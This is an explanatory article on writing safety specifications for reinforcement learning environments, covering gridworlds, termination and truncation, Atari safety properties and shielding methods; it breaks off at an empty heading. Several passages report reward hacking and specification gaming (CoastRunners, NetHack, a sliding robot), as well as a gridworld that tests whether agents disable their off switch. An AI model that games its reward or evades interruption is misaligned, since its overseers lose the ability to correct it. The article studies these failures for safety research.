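# Writing safety specifications for reinforcement learning environments with unstated constraints

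## Episodes, rewards and safety rules in simulated environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent acts in an environment, which is a game or simulator together with its rules, its reward and the code that starts and stops each run. A designer who wants the agent to avoid certain behaviour while it earns reward can write a safety specification, a checkable statement of what must not happen during a run, or may happen only within a set limit. Most environments also have unstated constraints, which are conditions that the designer relies on but has put in neither the reward nor the specification, such as how many steps a run may last or where the playing area ends. Training can produce behaviour that breaks these constraints.

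### A robot crossing a room

A robot starts in one corner of a room of five by five cells and has to reach a door in the opposite corner. At each step it takes one of four actions: left, right, up or down. A state describes the situation at one moment. For now, the robot's cell is enough to describe it, so there are 25 states. After each action the robot enters a new state and receives a reward, here −1 for each move and a further +50 for reaching the door. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the same two numbers in a set of small test environments for safety problems, where the −1 is meant to encourage the agent to finish sooner.

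The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance (up with probability 0.7, right with probability 0.3). One run from start to reset is an episode, and the recorded sequence of states and actions in it is a trace. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The shortest crossing takes eight moves and has a return of 50 − 8 = 42, while a detour of twelve moves has a return of 38. Designers often give later rewards less weight, using a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

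G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the short crossing yields a return of about 18.2 and the detour about 8.5. Taking the detour used to reduce the robot's return by a tenth and now reduces it by more than half, so this seemingly technical setting puts the robot under considerable time pressure.

A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards and the starting state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. The robot's position meets that condition for now, but it won't once the designer cares about the order of events.

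### Three safety rules and what they leave open

Now put an open stairwell in one cell, fresh varnish on several others and a bell button in a cell by the wall. The designer writes three safety properties, that is, three single rules within the safety specification:

- The robot must never enter the stairwell cell.
- It may leave at most two marks in the varnish.
- It must not go through the door before it has rung the bell.

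To check the stairwell rule, the designer needs a labelling function, which is code that marks each state as safe or unsafe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives two ways of turning such labels into a constraint. One limits the probability that an episode ever visits an unsafe state, and the other limits the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted. Without the discount, the expected number of visits differs from the probability only if the robot can fall more than once in an episode. That depends on what happens after a fall, which the rule does not specify.

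Two small grid environments from Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's open-source library of reinforcement learning environments, differ in whether a fall ends the episode. In *Frozen Lake*, the player crosses ice with holes in it, and falling into a hole ends the episode, so the player can fall at most once. In *Cliff Walking*, a player who steps off the cliff loses 100 points and goes back to the start, and can fall any number of times in an episode. The cliff cells are not among the possible states of *Cliff Walking*, because the move off the edge puts the player straight back in the starting cell. A labelling function that checks for cliff cells would therefore pass a trace containing a hundred falls, so the designer has to label the move instead.

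The varnish rule limits accumulated harm. Its upper limit is a cost budget, and the usual form, as Wachi and colleagues write it, is

E[ Σ γ_cʰ · c(s_h, a_h) ] ≤ ξ, summed over the steps h = 0 to H

where c is the cost of taking action a_h in state s_h (here 1 for each mark), γ_c is a discount rate for harm, ξ is the limit and E stands for the average over many episodes. The constraint consists of c, γ_c and ξ. The episode length H belongs to the decision process. Someone who doubles the length of the episode from 50 to 100 steps has thus halved the rate at which the robot may leave marks, without touching the rule. The average matters too: a robot that leaves no marks in nine episodes and twenty in the tenth averages two, and complies. (A stricter form in the same survey requires every episode to stay within the limit with probability 1.) With γ_c = 0.9, a mark made at step 30 counts for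 about 0.04 of a mark made at the start. And the count returns to zero at every reset, which is fine if someone revarnishes the floor between episodes and probably not what the designer meant if nobody does.

The bell rule concerns the order of events, which designers often express in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The robot's position isn't enough to check the rule, because a robot next to the door is in the same state whether or not it has rung the bell. The designer therefore has to add a yes-or-no entry for the bell, which doubles the number of states to 50. The wording also affects whether an unfinished episode counts as compliant. If the episode stops while the robot is still wandering about, the robot has complied, since it never went through the door. If the rule were "the robot must ring the bell and then leave", the same trace would be undecided, because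 the robot might have done both a few steps later. The bell rule also sets no limit on the time between ringing the bell and going through the door, so a ring from ninety steps earlier satisfies it, even if the people behind the door have forgotten it.

A robot that stays in its starting corner for the whole episode satisfies all three rules. Leike and colleagues addressed this problem by scoring agents on both task performance and safety, using a function that the agents cannot see. An agent that does nothing can score lower on this function than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

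Designers handle walls differently. In Sutton and Barto's grid example, an action that would take the agent off the grid leaves it in place and gives a reward of −1. In the environments of Leike and colleagues, the agent also stays in place but receives only the usual penalty for a step. Another designer might end the episode. None of the robot's three rules covers cells outside the room, so if the simulated wall has a gap, the robot can drive out through it and keep going without breaking any of them.

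### Termination and truncation

Gymnasium distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. After every step, the environment returns two yes-or-no values, "terminated" and "truncated", which the Farama Foundation's *Env* defines. "Terminated" is true when the agent has reached a terminal state defined by the decision process, which can be good, such as reaching the goal, or bad, such as walking into lava. "Truncated" is true when a condition outside the decision process, typically a time limit, has stopped an episode that could have continued. In Frozen Lake, falling into a hole or reaching the goal terminates the episode, and a limit of 100 steps on the small map or 200 on the large one truncates it.

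Earlier versions of the interface had a single signal, "done", for both endings, and many programmers treated the two as identical. In July 2022, the library's maintainers checked the top four search results for tutorials on one common algorithm and found that only one distinguished between the two endings, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. The same post explains that time limits exist mainly to keep an agent from wandering in circles forever, and that the agent does not know about the limit because its observations do not include it. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the limit as a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment, which the library applies by default, so a person who reads only the rules of the game will not find it either.

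If the door locks after twenty steps and the task is to get out before then, the deadline is part of the task. Running out of time is then a termination rather than a truncation, and the agent's observations must include the time remaining, as the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains.

Leaving the playing area is harder to classify as termination or truncation. Towers and colleagues describe truncation only in terms of time, but the library's documentation also gives the example of a robot going out of bounds. In Sutton and Barto's pole-balancing task, however, running the cart off its track counts as failure, just as dropping the pole does. The designer decides whether leaving the area ends the task or only interrupts it.

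### Four kinds of unstated constraint

The gaps in the robot's rules are of four kinds, and they recur in much larger environments.

The maximum length of an episode can change an agent's incentives. Leike and colleagues set it at 100 steps. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran the same environments with language models as the agents and cut the limit to 50 to save computation. One of the environments tests whether an agent will disable its own off switch. A tile on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of freezing the agent, which then receives −1 per step until the episode ends. The agent can lose nearly 100 points from an interruption under the original limit and nearly 50 under the shorter one, so the shorter limit weakens its incentive to disable the switch.

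How an episode ends can matter as much as the rewards. In Frozen Lake, falling into a hole earns a reward of 0, the same as a step on solid ice. A player who falls in on the fifth move and a player who wanders until the step limit both finish with a return of 0, so only the type of ending distinguishes them.

A designer also relies on assumptions about what the simulator permits. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Its designer had assumed something false about the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues think such assumptions are seldom explicit and are more likely to be "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

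The last kind of constraint is one that a human player takes for granted. In an example from Leike and colleagues, someone who asks a robot to carry a box across a room also wants it not to break the vase in its path, scratch the furniture or bump into people. Leike and colleagues consider a full list of such constraints laborious to write and brittle in use. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, traces many failures to designers who expect a program to approach a task much as a person would, and so leave out of the code the constraints a person would respect anyway.

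A single word can convey much of this common sense. In one of the gridworlds, a tile of whisky gives the agent 5 points and then randomises 90% of its later actions. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports experiments in which the agents learned the layout and the mechanics of movement but none of the safety objectives. The description called the whisky an "item" worth 5 points, so the agent had to drink it to discover an effect that a person might have guessed from the word "whisky".

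### Wrong reward, missing constraint or failing agent

When an agent does something its designer dislikes, the problem may be in the reward, the constraints or the agent, and each needs a different fix.

In an exercise from Sutton and Barto, a robot in a maze receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, without discounting, and after a while it shows no improvement. Every escape gives a total reward of 1 however long it takes, so the reward does not favor faster escapes. More often, the reward measures a stand-in for the real aim. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack in which many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels killing monsters, because the game's score rewarded that and the actual goal was too rare an event to learn from. Gaining reward in a way the designer did not intend is called reward hacking. The best-known case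 is the boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circled for points instead of finishing.

A constraint is missing when the reward is for something reasonable but the environment lets the agent earn it in a way nobody wanted. In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, but the quickest route pushes a box to where no one can retrieve it. Dharna and colleagues also count such cases as reward hacking, but they distinguish a missing constraint from a bad reward by the repair it needs, which is a change to the environment rather than to the reward. They admit that the distinction is fuzzy, since a designer can often fix the same behaviour either way.

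The two repairs are not equivalent, though. Suppose the room's designer replaces the limit of two marks in the varnish with a penalty of one point per mark. If the short way across leaves three marks, its return without discounting is 42 − 3 = 39, which still beats the detour's 38. The robot therefore drives through the varnish, which the limit would have prevented. A penalty prevents this only if it outweighs what the robot gains by taking the short way.

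Sometimes an agent fails under a correct specification because it is incompetent. In a gridworld where the lava moves between training and testing, the reward and the hidden performance function are identical, yet Çağatan and Zhao measured an average score of −34 for the language model GPT-5-mini, against a best possible score of about 40. In one trace, the model moved up while directly beneath a lava tile because it had wrongly reasoned that it was in line with the safe gap, an error that no additional rule about lava would have prevented.

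An agent may also competently pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use that name for cases where an agent learns a goal that produces good results in training but bad ones in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of an agent rewarded if and only if it collects a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which coincided with collecting the coin during training but not afterwards. Improving an agent's model of how the world responds to actions should make an incompetent agent safer. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that it can make an agent with the wrong goal worse, since the agent then plans more competently towards that goal.

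These faults can occur together, and a score does not always reveal them. On the off-switch test, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 41 on the hidden performance function, which is close to the maximum and consistent with accepting interruption. But Çağatan and Zhao read its traces and found that it had misidentified the interruption tile as an object to collect, moved onto it and, once frozen, inferred that it had picked the object up.

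## Forty-three safety properties for Atari games

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, are far larger environments than a room of 25 cells, and researchers commonly use their scores to compare reinforcement learning agents. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote a safety specification of 43 properties by hand for about thirty of these games. They then checked whether agents that others had already trained on the score alone satisfied these properties. The results therefore show how much safe behaviour an agent learns as a by-product of collecting points. The researchers call their choice of properties "highly subjective", but they believe a highly reliable agent should always satisfy all of them.

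### Labels from lives, points and pixels

The agents play in the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs the original games in an emulator. A game's complete state is 128 bytes of memory plus a few registers and timers. The agent sees only the 210-by-160-pixel picture and responds with one of 18 joystick actions, including doing nothing. Apart from the picture, the software reads only the score and the number of remaining lives from the emulator.

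Giacobbe and colleagues wrote labelling functions that use the actions so far, the pictures, the lives and the points. They did not read the console's memory directly because they found it difficult to interpret correctly, even for simple properties.

Many of the properties only require the player not to lose a life. The labelling function compares the life counter with its value in the previous state and marks the current state as unsafe if the number has fallen. As in Cliff Walking, a single state isn't enough to determine the label.

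Other functions use the score. In Boxing, the agent loses a point each time the opponent lands a hit, and the opponent wins by knockout after 100 hits. The function adds up the lost points and marks the state as unsafe when the total reaches −100. This works because the agent cannot lose points in any other way, which the function does not check.

Some properties cannot be checked from either counter. In the shooting game Assault, the player's gun overheats after too many shots in a short time, and overheating costs a life, just as an enemy hit does. The life counter drops in both cases, but the game also draws a heat bar in the lower right corner of the screen, which can be used to tell them apart. For properties like Assault:overheat, the labelling functions check for pixels of particular colours in particular places, or track objects across the screen. Giacobbe and colleagues report that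 these functions are by far the most work to write and the most prone to mistakes.

A labelling function may also not match its description. In the preprint, Giacobbe and colleagues say Boxing:no-enemy-ko means that the agent must not get knocked out. In the documentation of their code, *bounded-prescience*, an agent violates the property of that name if the match ends without the agent knocking out its opponent, and a separate property, Boxing:knock-out, covers the agent's own defeat. An agent that wins on points therefore satisfies the rule in the preprint but violates the one in the documentation.

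### Easy rules and perfect games

To help interpret the results, Giacobbe and colleagues picked out some properties that they expected agents to satisfy. They call a property shallow if recent actions always cause its violations. More exactly, whenever a trace reaches an unsafe state, some state at most ten frames earlier (a sixth of a second at 60 frames per second) must have offered a safe way to continue. Assault:overheat and DoubleDunk:out-of-bounds are both shallow, and neither requires long-term planning. In Assault, the player can stop firing just before the gun overheats. DoubleDunk:out-of-bounds forbids stepping off the court in a basketball game, and a player about to cross the line can turn round.

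The other class, "minimal", has two definitions. In the preprint, a property is minimal if a player must satisfy it to reach even 10% of a human reference score. An example is Bowling:no-hit, which marks a state as unsafe when the ball misses all the pins. This property is not shallow, because the throw that causes the miss happens hundreds of frames earlier. In a short conference abstract that Giacobbe and colleagues published under the same title in May 2021, a property is minimal if agents that act at random satisfy it more than half the time, so an agent that satisfies one has not shown much.

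Most of the 43 properties belong to neither class, and some of them are demanding. Bowling:no-strike marks every failure to score a strike as unsafe, so only a perfect bowler can satisfy it. Never losing a life is nearly as hard in many games. The specification mixes things a player should obviously not do with standards of play that few humans would meet. An agent that violates Bowling:no-strike is probably just not good enough at bowling, whereas an agent that overheats its gun could have avoided this by doing less. A count of violated properties includes both kinds, so it is a poor measure of how dangerous an agent is.

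### Following every trace to its end

Giacobbe and colleagues wanted to check every trace an agent could produce, not just a sample. This is feasible because an Atari game is deterministic once it has started, so the same actions from the same state always lead to the same result. The trained agents are also deterministic and always choose the same action in the same situation.

The only variation between runs comes from the starting state. Before the agent takes over, the game advances for a number of frames without input. Giacobbe and colleagues used 30 different delays, which gave them 30 starting states. From each one, they let the agent play until the run ended and applied the labelling function to every state along the way. An agent passes a property if none of its 30 traces contains an unsafe state. If it fails, the share of safe traces measures how close it came, so an agent with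 27 safe traces is 90% safe.

To choose the agents, they ranked 29 learning algorithms by the number of games in which each was among the five best, then kept those with trained agents available. This left A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow, to which they added the older DQN for comparison. All five date from 2018 or earlier, so the results describe the leading Atari agents of that period, not today's.

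Testing seven agents against 43 properties gave 301 analyses (the preprint counts different implementations of the same algorithm as separate agents). The agent passed in 72 of them, or 24%. There were 24 properties that every agent violated and only four that every agent satisfied, three of which were minimal. IQN had the most safe traces, followed by A3C and Ape-X.

The failures did not match human ideas of difficulty. Some agents avoided dying in certain games, which Giacobbe and colleagues consider hard for people, yet every agent overheated its gun in Assault. Two implementations of the same algorithm, DQN, also differed noticeably in safety. An agent's safety therefore depended partly on training details that nobody had chosen with safety in mind.

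In most analyses, either all 30 traces were safe or none were. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that their properties are robust to random variation in the game. But the 30 starting states all lie within about half a second of play, so in some games the traces may agree because they begin almost identically.

In the conference abstract, Giacobbe and colleagues report 42 properties and six agents, and no longer name Ape-X among the algorithms. The number of properties that every agent violated is still 24.

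### Safety and score

Agents with more safe traces also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.69. If the relationship is linear, differences in reward account for about 48% of the variation in safety. Some of this correlation arises because several labelling functions use the score. For example, losing 100 points in Boxing both lowers an agent's reward and makes its trace unsafe.

The correlation also does not mean that an agent earns more by becoming safer. When Giacobbe and colleagues forced agents to avoid violations, using a method described below, the average reward rose only marginally. A well-trained agent may be better at both scoring and avoiding violations. Training on points gives an agent little reason to learn safer play if it brings few extra points, which is how Giacobbe and colleagues explain the violations. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*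 (2026) reports the same pattern in a much simpler environment, a grid with lava, where an agent reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

No algorithm that Giacobbe and colleagues tested reached a safety score of 50%. DQN produced no safe traces for 26 of the 43 properties, and even IQN, the safest algorithm, produced none for 21. Many combinations of agent and property therefore had violations in every run. These results conflict with the preprint's conclusion, where they write that "most agents satisfy most of the safety properties most of the time" and that relatively rare violations remain.

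### What a pass leaves open

Giacobbe and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes (18,000 frames), sooner than in earlier work, so that they could check more traces. A pass therefore means that the agent did not violate the property in the first 18,000 frames from any of the 30 starting states, so an agent that first overheats its gun in the sixth minute would still pass.

The formal description of the check has a single terminating state, which always counts as safe, so it does not distinguish termination from truncation. If a player loses its only life as the game ends, the labelling function therefore has to label the loss before the terminating state, or the loss will be missed. Timing matters even more for the version of Boxing:no-enemy-ko in the code, because a match without a knockout only becomes a violation when it ends, so a run that stops earlier has no violation to label.

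Short runs also let an agent pass Assault:overheat by playing badly, because an agent that enemies destroy quickly has little time to overheat its gun. The property for losing lives would reveal this, but only to someone who looks at both results.

The check also leaves out a common source of randomness. Many Atari experiments use "sticky actions", where the environment has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the previous action. Others hold each action for three, four or five frames, with equal probability. Each decision then has three possible outcomes, so 20 decisions, or little more than a second of play, can produce about 3.5 billion different traces. With sticky actions, there is no limit on how long an action may repeat. Following every trace is impractical in either case, so a tester has to sample them. An agent that passed from all 30 starting states might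 still violate a safety property when an action repeats unexpectedly.

### The first Seaquest shield

Giacobbe and colleagues added a shield instead of retraining the agents that failed. A shield is a component that blocks an action when it would lead to a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) had introduced shields to reinforcement learning a few years earlier, in a form that needs a simplified model of the environment.

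One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. When the inlet valve is open, one to two litres flow in per second and zero to one litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds each time it opens. In the worst case, opening the valve adds six litres before it can close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The agent can still do anything else, such as learning when the heater uses least energy.

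Alshiekh and colleagues construct a shield by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its environment, which may make any move that the simplified model allows. Their algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of this set. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions in advance or replace a forbidden action with a safe one after the agent chooses it.

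They also tested a shield on Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, collects divers and has to surface for oxygen. The shield enforced two rules:

- The submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out.
- It must not surface while it has enough oxygen but no diver on board.

The agent, a version of DQN, saw only the screen. The shield received the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator. With the shield, the agent never broke either rule and scored about the same as it did without the shield.

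This guarantee holds only while the game behaves as the model predicts. If the environment makes a move that the model excludes, the algorithm counts this as a win for the agent, because no shield can prepare for something its model rules out. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) tested such a case in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. Their Seaquest shield assumed that a submerged submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. This was true during training, and the shield prevented the agent from running out of oxygen in every episode. For the evaluation, they changed the game so that oxygen drained twice as fast once it had fallen to a certain level. The agent with the unchanged shield then failed in every episode, because the shield sent the submarine up too late, even though its rule about oxygen was still correct.

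Georgescu and colleagues repaired the shield automatically. A monitor compares the game with the shield's assumptions, and when it finds a mismatch, a second program weakens the assumption until it fits what has happened. If no shield can then meet the whole specification, the program weakens some of the goals too. In Seaquest, it dropped some requirements to reach divers at certain depths but kept the rule about oxygen. With this repair, the agent never ran out of oxygen in the evaluation, although its average reward was 59, compared with 225 in training. Two agents that learned under a cost limit and had no shield were also safe, but only because they played very cautiously, with average rewards of 20 and 22.

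The repair works only if someone has written the assumption down. A monitor can detect that oxygen is draining too fast only because the specification includes a rate to compare it with.

### Looking five steps ahead

Nobody had a simplified model for each of the thirty or so games in Giacobbe and colleagues' suite, and building one by hand for each game would have been a great deal of work. They used the emulator itself instead. It can save its state, run forward and return to the saved state, so a shield can try out actions before the agent commits to one. They call this a bounded-prescience shield, because it looks ahead by a fixed number of steps, H. At each step of the game, it works as follows:

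1. The agent ranks the available actions from most to least preferred.
2. The shield runs the emulator forward from the agent's favourite action and looks for a continuation of H steps without an unsafe state.
3. If it finds one, the agent takes this action. Otherwise the shield returns to the saved state and tries the next action in the ranking.
4. If no action has a safe continuation, the agent takes its original favourite.

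Under the formal definition, an action counts as safe if at least one of its continuations is safe. Requiring only one makes sense because the agent will still be able to choose that continuation later. In the preprint's introduction, Giacobbe and colleagues instead write that all of an action's continuations must be safe, which would be much stricter, since a player can nearly always find some way to get hit.

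The agent needs the fallback in the last step because it has to do something, but the fallback considerably weakens the guarantee. Giacobbe and colleagues define a policy as "bounded safe" if it chooses an action with a safe continuation whenever one exists. When none exists, any action satisfies the definition. A shielded agent can therefore enter a hopeless position just beyond the look-ahead, lose a life there and still count as bounded safe. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this, as long as their model is right, because they exclude states from which a violation is unavoidable, however far away.

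Looking three steps ahead was enough to eliminate violations of the simple properties, though the main experiments used five steps. Giacobbe and colleagues' conference poster gives averages over all the agents for four shallow properties. The shield raised the shares of safe traces from 5%, 20%, 40% and 86% to 100% in all four cases. It also fixed violations of some harder properties, mostly those that an agent had already satisfied in most of its traces.

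The shield made little difference to the rest. According to the conference abstract, the number of properties that all six agents satisfied rose from 4 to 9, but the number that none of them satisfied only fell from 24 to 22. DQN had no safe traces for 26 properties without the shield, and it still had none for those properties with it. Giacobbe and colleagues' claim in the preprint that the shield improves the safety of all agents "across all games" is therefore too strong.

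A longer look-ahead would help, but it can require much more computation. With n possible actions, there are up to nᴴ sequences of H steps. For all 18 joystick actions, that is 5,832 sequences for three steps, about 1.9 million for five and about 3.6 trillion for ten. In practice, the shield rarely has to try them all. It checks the agent's own choices first and explores alternatives only when those choices lead to a violation. It also keeps a record of unsafe paths from one step to the next. The search is therefore fast while the agent is out of danger and slow when safe continuations are hard to find, which is when the shield matters most.

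This method cannot enforce Bowling:no-hit. By the time the miss is five steps away, the ball has been rolling towards the gutter for hundreds of frames and no joystick action can prevent the miss. Every continuation is unsafe, so the shield leaves the agent's action unchanged. To prevent the miss, the shield would have to look ahead from the moment of the throw, and even 100 steps would produce a 126-digit number of possible action sequences. The poster lists Bowling:no-hit among the minimal properties, which all the agents in the published results satisfied without a shield.

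The look-ahead also relies on the game being deterministic. If the environment sometimes repeats the previous action, the real game can depart from the safe continuation the shield found.

### Shielding in a learned model

An agent learning in the real world cannot save its state, try something dangerous and then go back. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaces the emulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from experience to predict what will happen next. The paper still labels states as safe or unsafe, using labels from Giacobbe and colleagues.

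Their system trains two policies, a task policy to earn points and a backup policy only to avoid violations. Before each action, the shield uses the world model to simulate 512 futures in which the task policy stays in control. Each future lasts 15 steps, and another network estimates the danger beyond that, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play. The shield is meant to keep the probability of a violation within this period below 10%. Since the estimate may be off by up to 9 percentage points, the shield lets the task policy act only if at least 99% of the simulated futures are safe, which allows at most five unsafe futures out of 512. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

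Goodall and Belardinelli tested the system on Assault and Seaquest, using DreamerV2, an agent that already learns a world model to play. The shield reduced violations during training by 27% in Assault, from 11,726 to 8,579, and by 69% in Seaquest, from 15,697 to 4,889. The best score rose in Assault and fell in Seaquest. They trained each agent only once, so chance could account for part of these differences, and they call the results "far from complete".

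The shield looks much further ahead than five steps and works during training, for which Goodall and Belardinelli consider both the emulator-based shield and the original kind too unwieldy. But it no longer guarantees anything in the strict sense. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they work out what remains. If the shield could sample futures from the real game, it would need

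m ≥ (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

samples to estimate the probability of a violation to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off. With 512 samples and ε = 0.09, δ is about 0.0005, so the estimate would almost always be good enough. With a learned model, the required number of samples is four times as high, which raises δ to about 0.25 for the same 512 samples. Even this weaker bound holds only if the model is very accurate. For a look-ahead of 30 steps, its predicted probabilities for the next state may be wrong by no more than 0.003 in total, whatever state the game is in. Goodall and Belardinelli admit that this is a strong assumption, and suggest that accuracy in the states relevant to safety may be enough.

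The assumption fails at the start of training, when neither the model nor the backup policy has learned anything. An agent has to commit some violations to learn what they look like, whereas the original Seaquest shield prevented violations from the first step.

### Newer agents on the same labels

The same paper comes closest to re-testing the 2021 results. Goodall and Belardinelli trained IQN and Rainbow from the original study, along with DreamerV3, a newer agent with a world model, on five of the games. This time they switched sticky actions on. The table gives the number of violations during 10 million steps of training, with one training run per agent.

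| Game | Safety rules | DreamerV3 | DreamerV3 with shield | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Do not get hit or overheat the gun | 18,745 | 12,638 | 24,462 | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | Stay in bounds and clear the ball before shooting | 877,499 | 66,248 | 188,363 | did not converge |
| Enduro | Do not crash the car | 167,933 | 132,147 | 129,012 | 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | Do not lose energy or a life | 427,476 | 10,936 | 284,909 | 612,762 |
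| Seaquest | Surface only with a diver, do not get hit or run out of oxygen | 73,641 | 40,147 | 53,516 | 67,101 |

Without a shield, DreamerV3 was no safer overall than the older agents. It had fewer violations than IQN only in Assault, and in Double Dunk it had one violation for every eleven steps. These numbers include early training, when the agent still played badly, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues tested fully trained agents. The numbers therefore don't show how many of the 43 properties DreamerV3 would satisfy once fully trained.

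The shield reduced DreamerV3's violations in all five games, by between 21% in Enduro and 97% in Kung-Fu Master. In Enduro, IQN and Rainbow had fewer violations without a shield than DreamerV3 had with one, and Goodall and Belardinelli could not explain why. DreamerV3's best scores were about the same or higher with the shield, and in Seaquest its best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that this is because the safety rules in these games mostly coincide with good play, and note that this will not always be true.

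In this version of the Seaquest rule, the submarine may surface only with a diver on board, so a submarine with no diver and hardly any oxygen breaks the specification whether it surfaces or stays down. In their earlier paper, Goodall and Belardinelli made an exception that let the submarine surface without a diver when its oxygen fell below 4 units. But they also forbade surfacing with fewer than six divers while there was plenty of oxygen, on the grounds that doing so makes the game unnecessarily hard. The two papers' violation counts for surfacing are therefore not comparable.

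All these labels apply to single states. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the method to rules about the order of events. An automaton runs alongside the game and keeps track of what has happened. It serves the same purpose as the extra entry for the bell that the robot needed in the varnished room. One Seaquest rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton needs 31 states for this rule because it has to count the steps.

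The 2023 shield estimated what would happen if the task policy stayed in control. The newer shield estimates what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and then handed control to the backup policy. It can therefore permit a risky move as long as the backup policy could still recover, so it interferes less often. In Seaquest, with five training runs per agent, the newer shield led to higher returns than the 2023 shield and kept the violation rate low. DreamerV3 also had a low violation rate without any shield on a rule that combined surfacing only with a diver, never running out of oxygen and not getting hit, because that rule is close to a description of how to play well.

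The method has a mathematical guarantee for small environments, which depends on the length of the episode. The designer chooses the highest acceptable probability of a violation in an episode, and the shield has to divide this allowance among the steps, most simply in equal shares. With an allowance of 5%, each step may carry a risk of 0.05% if the episode lasts 100 steps, but only 0.005% if it lasts 1,000. Extending the time limit from 100 steps to 1,000 therefore makes the shield ten times as strict at every step, which may stop the agent from doing things it used to do.

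## Time limits in gridworlds and a hopping robot

A time limit can also change what an agent learns to do, even without a safety rule or shield. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this effect in small puzzles and simulated robots. They distinguish two kinds of task. In one, the limit is part of the task, as with the door that locks after twenty steps. In the other, the agent should do well for as long as it runs, and the designer stops each episode early only so that the agent practises from many situations. The two kinds need different learning rules, but much of the software of the time used a single rule that suited neither.

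### States that differ only in the time left

A robot two cells from its goal has time to reach it with ten steps left, but not with one. If the robot observes only its position, it can't distinguish these cases. Its position then doesn't meet the Markov condition, because what happens next also depends on the time left. Pardo and colleagues picture the environment as a stack of T copies of itself, one for each step of the episode. Every action moves the agent to the next copy, and an action in the last copy ends the episode. An agent that doesn't observe the time treats all the copies as one environment.

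To such an agent, the time limit looks like a random event that could end the episode at any step. How likely this seems in a given cell depends on the agent's policy, even though the environment stays the same. For example, if the agent spends an entire episode of T steps in its starting cell, one in T of its steps there ends the episode, but if it always leaves immediately, no episode ends there.

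### Two learning rules

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of a state, which is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. They usually bootstrap, using the current estimate for the next state to improve the estimate for the present one. After each step, the algorithm computes a target y and moves its estimate towards y.

When the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues add the remaining time to the agent's input, which they call time-awareness. The target is then

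y = r, if the episode has ended for any reason
y = r + γ · v̂(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, v̂ is the estimated value and T − t − 1 is the number of steps left on arrival in s′. Nothing after the limit counts.

When the limit is only a convenience for training, the agent needs no clock, but the value of the last state still counts:

y = r, if the environment itself ended the episode
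y = r + γ · v̂(s′), otherwise, including at the time limit

Pardo and colleagues use the term partial-episode bootstrapping for including the estimated value of the next state in the target when a time limit ends an episode. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and could continue forever. With γ = 0.99, every state is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. At the time limit, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. A program that treats the limit as a termination uses a target of 1 instead. The same posture has a target near 100 in the middle of an episode and 1 at the end, so the estimate settles between them.

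This error can get worse as the agent improves. Pardo and colleagues compared agents with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm. With γ = 0.99, the agent without a clock often kept up at first and then levelled off, because a more skilful agent reaches the time limit more often. Without discounting, training the agent without a clock often failed completely. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the agent with a clock learned that its expected return falls as time runs out, while the agent without one learned the same value for every step.

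Agents without a clock still do reasonably well in many environments. The limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, or the observations may contain a substitute for a clock, such as the distance covered so far. A low γ also helps, because the agent then gives little weight to rewards beyond the next few steps.

### The Last Moment problem

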